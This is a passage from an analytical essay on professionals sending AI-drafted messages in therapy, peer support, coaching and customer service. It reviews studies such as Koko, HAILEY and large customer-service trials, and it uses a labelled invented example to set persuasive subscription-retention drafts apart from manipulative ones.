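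In these settings a draft can get every fact about the client right and still mislead. Suppose a woman tells her therapist that her brother has stopped calling, and the therapist sends a drafted reply: "I've been thinking about what you said about your brother, and I can hear how much it hurts." The reply is probably right about the client, but it also describes what the therapist has been doing, and that part is untrue if a model wrote it and she only glanced at it between appointments. Checking the draft against the client's notes, as a doctor checks a draft against the chart, would not catch this, because only the therapist knows how much attention she gave.

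Paying attention to a client's message also has a practical use. A therapist who writes her own reply has to decide what the client meant, and she will probably remember it at the next session. If she only approves a draft, she may not remember, and the client will arrive assuming she understands more than she does.

### Therapists caught using ChatGPT

In 2025 Laurie Clarke reported in MIT Technology Review on clients who had discovered their therapists using ChatGPT. Al-Sibai retells several of their stories in *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*. Hope, a 25-year-old American, messaged her therapist for support after her dog died, and got a kind reply about how hard it must be not to have him by her side. The therapist had forgotten to delete a line above the reply that referred to a "more human, heartfelt" version in a gentle, conversational tone. Hope, who had gone into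 therapy because she had difficulty trusting people, said she felt "kind of betrayed" and trusted her therapist less afterwards.

The therapist explained that she had used AI because she had never had a dog. She could have told Hope that and asked what the dog was like. The draft hid her lack of experience, which would have been a fairly natural reason to ask.

Declan, a 31-year-old in Los Angeles, discovered that his therapist was using ChatGPT when the therapist accidentally shared his screen during a video session. The therapist was typing in what Declan said and picking from the answers. Declan began voicing ChatGPT's suggestions before the therapist could, and the therapist seemed to think they were making progress. At the next session, which the therapist still charged for, Declan confronted him. The therapist cried and said he had run out of ideas for helping Declan.

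Clarke had a milder experience with her own therapist, who sent her an email that was longer and more polished than usual. It pleased her at first, because the length suggested that the therapist had taken time over each of her points. Then she noticed an unfamiliar font and American-style dashes. The therapist said that she dictated her longer emails to an AI tool. That may well have been true, but Clarke still suspected that the therapist had put Clarke's whole message into ChatGPT.

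Once Clarke became suspicious, she could no longer treat the length of that email as a sign of time spent. Clients may now also doubt therapists who write every word themselves. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures from a text-based crisis hotline in India. Clients suspected AI in 1.5% of conversations that involved none, and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

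Clarke's cases can't show how common the practice is or how most clients would react. She found some of them by asking on Reddit, where people with a grievance were the most likely to answer, and clients who never noticed anything could not have come forward.

### Koko

The best-known case in peer support is Koko, a non-profit service that lets people exchange short anonymous messages of encouragement. On the chat platform Discord, a bot asks a person in distress a few questions and passes their answers to a volunteer, who writes back. According to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), Koko said that more than 2 million people had used it, most of them adolescents. In October 2022 it let volunteers have GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, draft a reply that they could send, edit or discard. In a demonstration, someone wrote that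 they were struggling to become a better person. The model's reply acknowledged that this was hard and ended by assuring them that they were not alone.

Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the test in a Twitter thread on 6 January 2023 that began "We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people", and he put the number of messages at about 30,000. Recipients had rated messages that AI composed under human supervision significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times had halved, to well under a minute. Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature within days. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped to write the messages. "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty," he added, and compared the difference to that between an e-card and a card someone has gone out to buy and post.

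Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from vulnerable people and then told them. Morris said they had misunderstood. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he explained that by "people" he meant himself and his team, who had come to find the messages formulaic and "kind of sterile". Every message written with AI help had carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

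If that is right, the episode is poor evidence that recipients reject supportive messages when they learn about the AI, which is the lesson people usually draw from it. Recipients gave their high ratings to labelled messages, and the staff, who had presumably read a great many of them, grew tired of the style. The ratings are also weak evidence that recipients accept such messages knowingly. A distressed teenager may not have noticed the label or known what Koko Bot was. Volunteers chose when to use the model, and recipients may have liked the replies partly because they came quickly. Morris told NBC News, in a story reposted as *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), that he had no official data to share. Even the number of messages is unclear, since *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* gives 30,000 as the number of posts for which Koko offered AI help and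 says volunteers accepted it about half the time.

Part of the dispute over consent was about whose consent mattered. Morris said that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it, but the volunteers opted in, not the recipients. He acknowledged to NBC that recipients could avoid the drafted messages only by not reading them. Koko's welcome page on Discord, which Edwards quotes in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, promised "real people who truly get you". The medical ethicist Arthur Caplan argued in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) that people with mental health problems need to give clear consent and that an independent committee should review what they are told. Morris replied that a university could have run the same test as exempt research and that users had signed an agreement before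 joining.

Morris's legal position was probably sound, because American rules on research with human subjects mainly bind organisations that take federal money, and Koko took none. The critics have the better ethical case, because Koko could easily have explained the feature in two plain sentences and let recipients ask for replies without it. Morris seems to have worried instead about the feature's effect on volunteers. Kowatek's *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users* reports that he disliked the idea of peer support turning into an "assembly line" for approving prewritten answers.

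### HAILEY: suggestions on the supporter's own text

A year before Koko's test, Sharma, Lin and colleagues tried a different kind of help on TalkLife, another large peer-support platform. (This Sharma is not the one behind the ophthalmology experiment.) *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022) describes their system, HAILEY, which comments on a reply while the supporter is writing it. If someone posts that their job gets more stressful every day and the supporter types "Don't worry! I'm there for you," HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding a question about whether the person has talked to their boss. The supporter can accept, reword or ignore either suggestion.

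The trial randomly assigned 300 TalkLife users to write with HAILEY (139 people) or without it (161). Both groups first had a short lesson on empathy. Each person then answered ten real TalkLife posts. The researchers had excluded posts about suicide or self-harm. Other TalkLife users compared replies from the two groups and judged the reply written with HAILEY more empathic 46.9% of the time, the unaided one more empathic 37.4% of the time, and the two equal the rest of the time. The researchers also used software to score the empathy expressed in each reply on a scale from 0 to 6.

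| Supporters | Mean score with HAILEY | Mean score without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.77 | 1.48 | 19.6% |
| Those who said they found writing replies hard | 1.74 | 1.25 | 38.9% |
| Those who did not | 1.79 | 1.60 | 11.9% |

With HAILEY, people who said they struggled wrote replies that scored almost as high as everyone else's. This is an argument for such tools, since a volunteer who doesn't know what to say may otherwise write something clumsy or nothing at all. But this comparison is less reliable than the overall result, because the researchers asked about difficulty only at the end, and 20 minutes with HAILEY may have changed how hard people found the task.

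The percentages also make the effect look larger than it was, since the overall gain was 0.29 points on a six-point scale. Replies already on TalkLife to the same posts averaged 1.11, so the unaided group scored 0.37 points higher with only a short lesson and, probably, more motivation than the average user. The human raters' comparison is more convincing than the software's score, because a program that inserts phrases typical of empathy will easily score well on a program that looks for them. The people who wrote the original posts never saw the replies, so the trial measured how empathic the text appeared to others, not whether anyone felt understood.

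With HAILEY, unlike with a full AI draft, the supporter writes first. They have to read the post and decide what to say, so the reply starts from their own understanding. They then compare one or two marked sentences with what they wrote, which is easier than judging a finished message with nothing to compare it to. If anchoring occurs, they are anchored to their own text. They may also learn from the process. One participant realised that they tended to jump to suggestions before showing any empathy, and about 70% said they felt more confident afterwards.

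Suggestions of this kind can still lead supporters to claim experiences they never had, which is the same problem as with the therapist and the dog. In the group's analysis of usage, nearly two-thirds of participants mostly inserted suggestions directly, and one complained that HAILEY "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". A volunteer in a hurry could presumably also type three words and use suggestions for the rest of the message.

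### Full drafts on a crisis hotline

Pham and colleagues studied a much larger deployment of full drafts on the Indian WhatsApp hotline. From March 2025, counsellors could press a button at any point in a live conversation to get a full draft, which they could send, edit or reject. Most of the counsellors who answered the study's survey had postgraduate degrees in psychology, so they were far better trained than Koko's volunteers.

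Over seven months, 108 counsellors sent 94,209 messages while using the tool and substantially edited the draft for 27,778 of them, or 29%. For the other 71%, counsellors either rejected the draft or sent it nearly unchanged. The study doesn't separate these two cases, so it can't show how often clients received nearly unchanged drafts.

Counsellors cut a question in 55% of the edited drafts, often to let the client lead. They removed expressions of empathy in about 33% and added them in only 7%. The HAILEY trial was based on the premise that supporters write too little that sounds empathic, but a few years later trained counsellors were deleting some of the empathic language the model supplied. In one edited message, the counsellor apparently added "I read your earlier msgs too", which is less polished than the surrounding text but which the AI draft could not honestly have included.

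Of the 56 counsellors who answered the survey, 98% found the tool helpful and 79% said it reduced their stress, which matters because counsellors handle several conversations at once, some of them about suicide. The tool also sometimes improved their understanding of a client. One counsellor had missed the significance of a husband's absence until she read a draft that mentioned it, which changed her view of the case. Earlier work at the same hotline found that counsellors with the tool did better on 23 measures of counselling quality.

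In 20 longer interviews with the same group of counsellors, 90% raised worries about authenticity, and one said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences". Several thought the model moved to coping techniques before the client had finished explaining the problem. In the survey, 20% of respondents said the tool helped most in conversations about suicide and self-harm, while 14% said it helped least in those conversations. Some counsellors used it less after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI.

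More than half of those interviewed also feared that they or others would lose skills. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, makes the same argument about the whole profession, and cites a study of doctors who had got used to AI assistance in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before they had used AI. Detecting growths is very different from answering a grieving client, and van Zyl acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from other fields. Still, it is plausible that a new counsellor who always starts from an AI draft will struggle when she moves from text to phone calls, as one of the hotline's volunteers feared.

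Pham and colleagues conclude that tools built around complete drafts may favour efficiency over the counsellor's engagement. They suggest offering single sentences or safety warnings instead, or limiting how often a counsellor can request a draft in one conversation. They did not measure client outcomes, so it remains unclear whether the drafts helped or harmed clients.

*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) describes a small study in which 9 of 12 peer supporters used AI suggestions, adopting 29% of them on average. One supporter proposed going further and letting the system take over for a while so that the supporter could have a break. A client who did not know about the break would keep confiding in a supporter who was no longer taking part in the conversation.

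CAIA, which Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) tested in *CAIA in Practice*, reads the emails in a German counselling service but leaves all the writing to the counsellor. It summarises the history with links back to the client's own sentences, maps the people the client mentions, and suggests hypotheses about what may be going on in the family and methods for the next step. In a four-week trial, 34 counsellors corresponded with trained students playing clients. They opened the suggested methods and hypotheses most often, though not by a wide margin, so they seem to have wanted a second opinion at least as much as a summary.

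With CAIA, the counsellor writes every sentence the client receives. But the client's trust can be misplaced here too, if the counsellor reads only the summary of a long and painful email before writing a warm reply. Links to the original text make the summary easy to check, but a busy counsellor may not follow them.

### What happens to the client's words

A therapist who pastes a client's email into a public chatbot gives it to a company that has no agreement with the client. Depending on the account and its settings, the company may keep the text or train future models on it. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires clinicians to have a contract with any company that handles patient information for them, and a free chatbot account doesn't include one. Deleting the client's name offers little protection, because a few details about a divorce, an illness and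 a small town can identify someone.

A 2024 survey by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy found that 64.2% of its members were concerned about data privacy in AI, while 11.6% of practitioners had used AI in their work. Their uses ranged from researching ideas for client work to simulating practice sessions, so the share who use it to draft messages to clients is probably smaller. One trauma therapist who uses AI in some sessions advises colleagues to explore the tools with their own problems rather than clients' material, even with identifying details removed.

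The BACP is adding AI to its Ethical Framework, the code its members agree to follow, partly to protect confidentiality. Such codes have limited reach in coaching. The International Coaching Federation can hold its members and the coaches it certifies to its ethical standards, but anyone can work as a coach without joining it.

A service can also avoid the problem by running a model on its own machines. The CAIA trial used an open model from the French company Mistral on self-hosted servers in Germany. A Danish team ran a model from Meta locally on two gaming graphics cards. A coach working alone is much less likely to set this up than to open ChatGPT in a browser.

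Keeping the text in-house protects it from outsiders, but the client may still object to a machine reading it. On the Indian hotline, counsellors worried less about confidentiality once they heard that client data stayed private and was not used for training, but the study did not collect clients' views.

### Coaching messages

There appears to be no trial of coaches sending AI drafts to their own clients. Existing studies concern weight, exercise and diabetes, and they either compare messages written entirely by a model with messages written entirely by people or test AI that replaces the coach. There are no comparable studies of executive, career or life coaching.

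*Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* (Huang, Berry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 87 adults in a year-long weight-loss programme. An experienced coach and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) each wrote messages for five scenarios, such as a week of weight gain. Participants imagined that the data in each scenario were their own and rated how helpful each message was, without yet knowing that AI had written some of them.

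In the first round, participants rated 89% of the coach's messages and 66% of ChatGPT's as at least somewhat helpful. The researchers then changed a few lines of the prompt to ask for a very encouraging and empathetic tone with touches of humour. In the second round, which used different participants, ChatGPT's share rose to 82%, while the coach's stayed about the same at 88%. The coach's remaining lead was small but statistically significant. Participants thought a person had written half of ChatGPT's messages, up from 30% in the first round.

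The participants' comments explain some of the remaining difference. They called ChatGPT's messages formulaic and sometimes bossy, and one compared them to "filling in boxes". The coach tended to wonder about causes and let the client make the plan, which one participant took as respect for her competence. Prompting could probably improve this too, but a coach who approves a directive draft has skipped thinking about what went wrong that week.

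*Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* reports better results for MHC-Coach, a model fine-tuned on a theory of how people move through stages of readiness to change. Of 632 participants, 68% preferred its messages to those of human experts when both matched their own stage. As in the weight-loss study, participants judged single messages, and a message that reads well may not make people more active.

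The closest evidence on outcomes comes from a programme with no human coach. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports a trial that referred 368 people at risk of diabetes to either a human-led remote programme or an app that sent personalised notifications about weight and exercise. The app did about as well on weight loss, activity and blood sugar. A later study asked participants about their experience of the two programmes, and they generally found the AI one unsatisfying, according to EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching*.

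These results suggest that people can change their habits with coaching they don't much enjoy, at least when the goals are measurable and the advice is fairly standard. They don't show what happens when a model writes a coach's messages and the client believes the coach is following her progress. She might do better than with the app because she doesn't want to let the coach down, but she might also give up if she found out that a model was writing the messages.

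### Does it matter who wrote it?

The case for drafted support starts from how little help many people get now. Many wait months for therapy, and many who post on a peer-support site get no reply or one like "Don't worry!" If a draft gives them a kinder and faster reply, it seems fussy to object that the volunteer had help with the wording. People have long borrowed words for condolence cards, and few would think less of a friend who asked someone else how to put it.

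Blind ratings give this view limited support. In the Danish study *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), 54 clinicians rated replies to five invented messages from patients in online cognitive behavioural therapy. Experienced therapists wrote half of the replies and the model wrote the other half, with its first attempt used each time. The clinicians rated overall quality almost equally, at 4.00 out of 5 for the model and 3.96 for the therapists, and rated the model higher on empathy, 4.31 to 4.08. Other experiments have found that AI messages can make people feel more heard, at least until they see the messages labelled as AI-written.

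The opposing argument is that support consists partly of someone making an effort for you, so a message produced without effort is worth less even if the words are identical. Morris makes this point about the e-card. That version of the argument is too strong, because a tired therapist's routine reply also takes little effort and can still help. But it seems right that clients draw conclusions from a message about its sender. Hope concluded that her therapist had felt something about the dog. Such a message comforts people because of a belief that may be false, and it may stop comforting them when they learn the truth.

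This concern also has a practical version that doesn't depend on anyone finding out. A therapist who understands a client can ask about what the client keeps avoiding, or tell him something he would rather not hear. Lamm's clinicians described the model's replies as polished but generic, sometimes too empathic, and not challenging enough. Replies in this style score well on a scale that rates empathy in a single message, but the scale can't measure what a client loses over ten weeks of them. None of these studies followed clients long enough to measure that either.

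The weight each argument deserves depends on the relationship. Koko's volunteers and recipients are anonymous and exchange a few sentences, so the wording is most of what they can give each other, and help with it is valuable. In therapy that lasts for months, each message is supposed to build on a shared history, and a client has good reason to mind if the therapist left some of the messages to an AI. Weight-loss coaching probably falls in between.

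The therapists in Lamm's study took a median of 18 minutes to write each reply. If a draft cut that to five, the client would lose 13 minutes of the therapist's thought, but the time saved over a week of such messages might let the therapist take somebody from the waiting list.

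## Suggested replies in customer service

A customer who asks a software company why her payroll won't run probably doesn't mind who wrote the answer, as long as it is reasonably polite and fixes the problem in time. Much of the worry about drafted therapy messages therefore doesn't apply to customer service, where the main concern is whether the suggestions are right. Customer service also has the largest studies of drafting assistants, because companies time and score their chats and can give the assistant to some agents before others.

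### A software company's support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells software to small and medium-sized American businesses. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Access spread slowly because agents first had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. On average, 5% of a team had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% had it by January 2021. Because agents got access at different times, the researchers could compare each agent's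 results before and after getting the assistant, and compare them with the results of colleagues who were still waiting for it.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomised experiment. The agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The analysis adjusts for lasting differences between agents, and a pilot that randomly gave the assistant to about half of some 50 agents produced similar results.

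The assistant ran on GPT-3. Its developer fine-tuned the model on past support chats labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. The developer then trained the model further to favour replies that expressed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

During a chat, the agent saw suggested replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and links to the company's internal documentation. The system suggested nothing when it had too little training data on a topic, whereas the New York hospital software drafted a reply to every message.

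| Measure | Before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not significant |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | −0.1, negligible |

The often-quoted gain of 14% comes from the 2023 working paper, and the published figure is 15%. Agents finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once.

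Agents in the bottom fifth by earlier performance gained the most, resolving 36% more issues per hour. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents resolved no more issues per hour than before, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted these agents or led them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Some of the ophthalmologists who reviewed drafts also settled for adequate replies.

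Customers, who sometimes swear at agents or type in capitals, became more polite. The average tone of their messages improved by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, or half a standard deviation. The agents' tone was already very positive and hardly changed, so customers may have been responding to quicker help or clearer English rather than to extra warmth. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Newer agents also became less likely to quit, although the company may have given the tool first to people it expected to stay.

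The assistant sometimes crashed, so the researchers could test whether agents had learned from using it. During outages, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this gain, perhaps because they had seen how customers reacted to wording they would not have tried themselves. The doctors in the colonoscopy study got worse when they lost their AI assistance, so the effect on skill may depend on whether people learn something from the tool that they can do without it. The outage results are noisy, though, and no outage lasted more than a few hours.

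### Experiments at other companies

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) reports an experiment at a company that sells subscriptions, where 138 agents began receiving suggested replies on different dates during 2021. The dates were unrelated to the agents' experience or earlier speed. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the agents replied 22% faster, sent more messages and scored higher for empathy. The researchers estimated a 70% cut in response time for a brand-new agent.

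The benefit depended on what the customer wanted. Customers' tone improved notably when they wrote to cancel and the agent could offer an alternative, but it barely improved when they were complaining again about a recurring problem, such as failed deliveries, that a kinder message could not fix. Customers who had just had a failed conversation with a chatbot sometimes took a very quick reply to mean that they were still talking to one, and in those chats slower replies improved their mood.

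*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised test, which took place at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents on its shopping platform Taobao an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year. Agents with the assistant used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, and in four out of five of those they sent it unchanged.

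Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but it shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave agents no new powers. Agents still had to refuse refunds that Taobao's rules did not allow, though they could do so sooner and more pleasantly.

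As at the software company, the best agents did worse with the assistant. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Top agents who used the assistant seem to have spent more time in their other open chats, and they answered more slowly later in a conversation.

Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean. The researchers grouped agents by their ratings over the previous four weeks, and an agent who had an unlucky month will usually do better the next month, with or without a new tool. Average ratings rose by 0.80 among the lowest-rated agents with the assistant, almost exactly the estimated effect. That would mean similar agents without the assistant hardly improved, which would be surprising. The repeat contacts are better evidence that top agents got worse, since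 the researchers did not use them to form the groups.

A few months later, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Taobao began testing an AI agent that talks to customers directly while a person watches and steps in when needed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that service again got faster, while repeat contacts and overall ratings did not change significantly. Ratings did rise in the chats that the AI agent was not allowed to handle and that people still answered alone, perhaps because those people had more time for each chat.

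### How good habits spread

The software company's assistant learned from chats that had gone well, giving more weight to those of the best agents, and suggested similar wording to agents in later chats. A new agent who did not know how to calm an angry customer could send a sentence that had worked for a more skilled agent. The best agents gained so little because the assistant was mostly offering them their own methods.

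The agents' writing changed in the way this explanation predicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar the chats of high-skill and low-skill agents were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same. The score was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. A single agent's chats scored 0.67 from one month to the next before agents had the assistant, so by that standard the gap between high-skill and low-skill agents' writing closed by about half. The low-skill agents' writing changed more. Some of the change could reflect what customers asked about.

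Copying suggested replies helped most with moderately rare problems, where it saved agents 14% of their time, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Most agents already know how to handle common problems such as password resets. Few have much experience with unusual tax questions, but millions of chats contain enough examples for a model to learn from.

The supply of good examples for training the model could shrink, however. Top agents at the software company followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work slipped, and the developer was using their chats to train later versions. If these agents stop working out their own answers, the model will increasingly learn from its own suggestions. The researchers saw no sign of decline, but the study covered only the first months of use.

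A good agent's way of investigating a problem is also harder to copy than her phrasing of the answer. The best agents at the software company asked more questions before they offered a solution. At Alibaba, customers whose agents used the assistant wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often just agreed with the agent. This is convenient when the suggested diagnosis is right, but when it is wrong, the agent has less information that might reveal the mistake.

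### One wrong suggestion, a thousand senders

An assistant spreads bad answers as efficiently as good ones. Suppose a shop refunds faulty goods for 60 days, and 1,000 agents each answer one question a day about this rule. Without an assistant, each agent has a 2% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. About 20 customers a day get a wrong answer, rising to about 33 on the worst day in a year of 250 working days.

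All 1,000 agents might instead send the same suggested reply, and it might be wrong on 2% of days because the model has picked up an old 30-day limit. Every customer would then get a wrong answer on five of the year's 250 days, and nobody would on the rest. The total for the year is 5,000 wrong answers in both cases.

In practice, agents ignore many suggestions. The last column of the table assumes that they follow 38%, the average at the software company, and otherwise answer from memory with the usual 2% error rate.

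| | Independent mistakes | Everyone sends the suggestion | 38% send the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wrong answers per day | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 140 | 53 |
| Wrong answers on a bad day | about 33 | 1,000 | about 390 |

The standard deviations come from a general formula. If n agents each have a probability p of making a mistake, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes, the variance of the number of wrong answers is

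**n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]**

The correlation between two agents' mistakes is 0 when the mistakes are independent and 1 when both agents send the same suggested reply. Even a small correlation matters in a large workforce, because its effect on the variance of the total number of mistakes grows with the number of agents. Among 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of that total more than three times as large as it would be if the mistakes were independent.

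Days with many wrong replies will probably come in a row, since a wrong suggestion stays wrong until someone notices it. Customers also lose the common remedy of contacting the company again and hoping for a better agent. If two agents each get the refund rule wrong 2% of the time, independently, the chance that both get it wrong is 0.04%. But when both send the same wrong suggestion, the second reply seems to confirm the first.

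The example exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because agents without AI share mistakes too. They attend the same training and copy from the same stock replies, and Alibaba's agents already had a searchable library of these. A shared mistake is also much easier to find than twenty agents' separate misunderstandings, and easier to correct once found. The company can change the suggestion, look up everyone who received it and pay them what it owes, as a tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed.

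So much depends on whether agents stop wrong suggestions. The Alibaba data allow a rough test, because Ni and colleagues checked whether the problem in each suggestion matched the one the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated agents used 40.4% of the matching suggestions and 37.0% of the others. The highest-rated agents used 19.7% and 15.5%. Use of mismatched suggestions was therefore lower by about a twelfth among the lowest-rated agents and about a fifth among the highest-rated. A suggestion in the wrong category may still contain a usable sentence, so these figures don't measure how often agents catch errors. Still, they give little reason to think that agents would stop most wrong refund answers.

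### What the usual measures record

A company might not notice for some time that its agents are sending wrong replies. Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle after 45 days and is wrongly told, in a friendly reply, that she is too late for a refund. The chat is short. She believes the agent and does not come back, so the company counts the problem as resolved. If she fills in the survey, she may well give five stars. The chat scores well on every measure in common use, even though she did not get the refund the company owed her.

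*Handling time* is the length of a chat. Customers benefit from short chats, but they benefit more from getting the right result, which sometimes takes longer. At Alibaba, some chats run long because the agent has to contact the seller or get approval for a solution. An agent who does this looks slower, when judged by handling time, than one who refuses the customer's request.

*Resolution rate* is the share of problems that the agent solves, and it depends heavily on who decides what counts as solved. Alibaba instead counts repeat contacts within three days, which are harder to skew favorably because they depend on what customers do. However, this measure misses customers who give up and those who find out two weeks later that no refund has arrived.

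Only some customers give satisfaction scores. At Alibaba, they rated about 15% of chats. The software company used a *net promoter score*, the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. In both cases, customers gave their scores soon after the chat, when they could judge the agent's manner but often not whether the answer was right. Tone scores have the same limitation, because a customer will thank an agent for wrong information if she doesn't know it is wrong.

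These measures protect customers from rudeness, long waits and agents who clearly don't know what to do, and the assistants have helped with all three. But neither Brynjolfsson and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues compared the answers with what customers were entitled to, so their results can't show whether the assistants changed how often agents wrongly refused customers.

The same measures also influence what agents and models do. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour and resolution rate made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. The developer trained the assistant on chats labelled with their handling time and whether the problem was resolved. If an earlier agent had politely but wrongly turned away the customer with the kettle in three minutes, the training data could have included that chat as an example to follow.

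## Persuasion and manipulation through drafted messages

The agent who wrongly turned away the customer with the kettle probably believed what he sent her. Other messages are meant to get the recipient to do something. A clinic wants a patient to take her tablets, a coach wants a client to keep running, and a company wants a subscriber to stay. Drafting assistants write such messages fluently, and whether a message helps or harms the recipient depends largely on how it persuades them.

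### Telling persuasion from manipulation

*Persuasion* here means any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment rather than giving them reasons. People can still disagree about how these definitions apply to a particular message, so it helps to ask some questions about it.

One test of whether a drafted message is manipulative is whether it is accurate, including in what it leaves out. A true statement about a drug's benefits can mislead if the doctor omits a common side effect. Another test is whether the message would still work if the recipient knew how and why it was written. A patient will probably still find a refill reminder useful after learning that the clinic sends one to everybody who misses a refill, but customers will stop hurrying to accept a "today only"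 offer once they learn that the company makes it every day. It also matters whether the recipient would endorse the message's aim, at least when calm.

Whether a message is manipulative doesn't depend only on whether the recipient endorses its aim. A debtor may not endorse the aim of a payment reminder, but an honest reminder doesn't manipulate anybody. A doctor who exaggerates the risk of a stroke to get a patient to take a drug she would want anyway has still deceived her, even though she shares the doctor's aim. An unwelcome aim is mainly a reason to look more closely at how the message tries to persuade.

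Much of the encouragement that professionals send is clearly acceptable. Suppose a patient stops taking her blood pressure tablets because she feels fine. A good draft would explain that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, that the tablets lower her risk of a stroke, and that the doctor would like to know why she stopped. A client who asked his coach in January to hold him to three runs a week may not enjoy a reminder in March, but he asked for it and knows its purpose. A busy professional might never write either message without a draft, which is an argument for the assistant. Persuasion by AI can also correct false beliefs. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, cite earlier work in which conversations with chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

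### An invented example: cancelling a subscription

A woman pays $10 a month to store her photos online. She writes to the company asking to cancel because money is tight and she hardly uses the service. Under the company's terms, she can use the plan until 30 June and download her photos for 90 days after that. Her photos would fit on a $3 plan. The company offers three months at half price to everyone who tries to leave.

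An informative draft might read:

"I've cancelled your plan, and we won't charge you again. You can use it until 30 June and download your photos for 90 days after that. This page explains how."

A persuasive draft might read:

"I can cancel this for you now, but your photos would fit on our $3 plan, which would keep them online and save you $7 a month. If you'd still rather cancel, I'll do it today if you reply 'yes'. You'd have until 28 September to download your photos."

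And a manipulative draft might read:

"I'm so sorry to hear this! Once your account closes, your family photos could be gone forever, and I'd hate that for you. I've spoken to my manager, who will let me do half price, but only if you decide today. Shall I keep your memories safe?"

The informative draft meets every criterion. Its one weakness is that it omits the $3 plan, which a customer short of money might have wanted.

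The persuasive draft is accurate, and the saving would be just as real if she knew that the company tells its agents to mention cheaper plans. The company wants to keep her, but she may not mind, since the offer deals with her problem. The draft is questionable because it makes her ask to cancel a second time. Some customers will forget to reply, and the company will keep charging them for a reason unrelated to the merits of the $3 plan. An agent could fix this by cancelling first and mentioning the cheaper plan afterwards.

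The manipulative draft fails every test. Its claims that the agent spoke to a manager and that the half-price offer ends today are both false. The customer would have no reason to rush if she knew that everybody gets the offer. She also wouldn't endorse the draft's aim, which is to keep her paying for something she hardly uses.

A careful agent might delete the claims about the manager and the deadline but leave the sentence about the photos. That sentence is literally true, because the photos do eventually disappear, but it frightens her only because she doesn't know about the 90 days. This edited version is probably the most worrying, since reviewers find false statements more easily than omissions.

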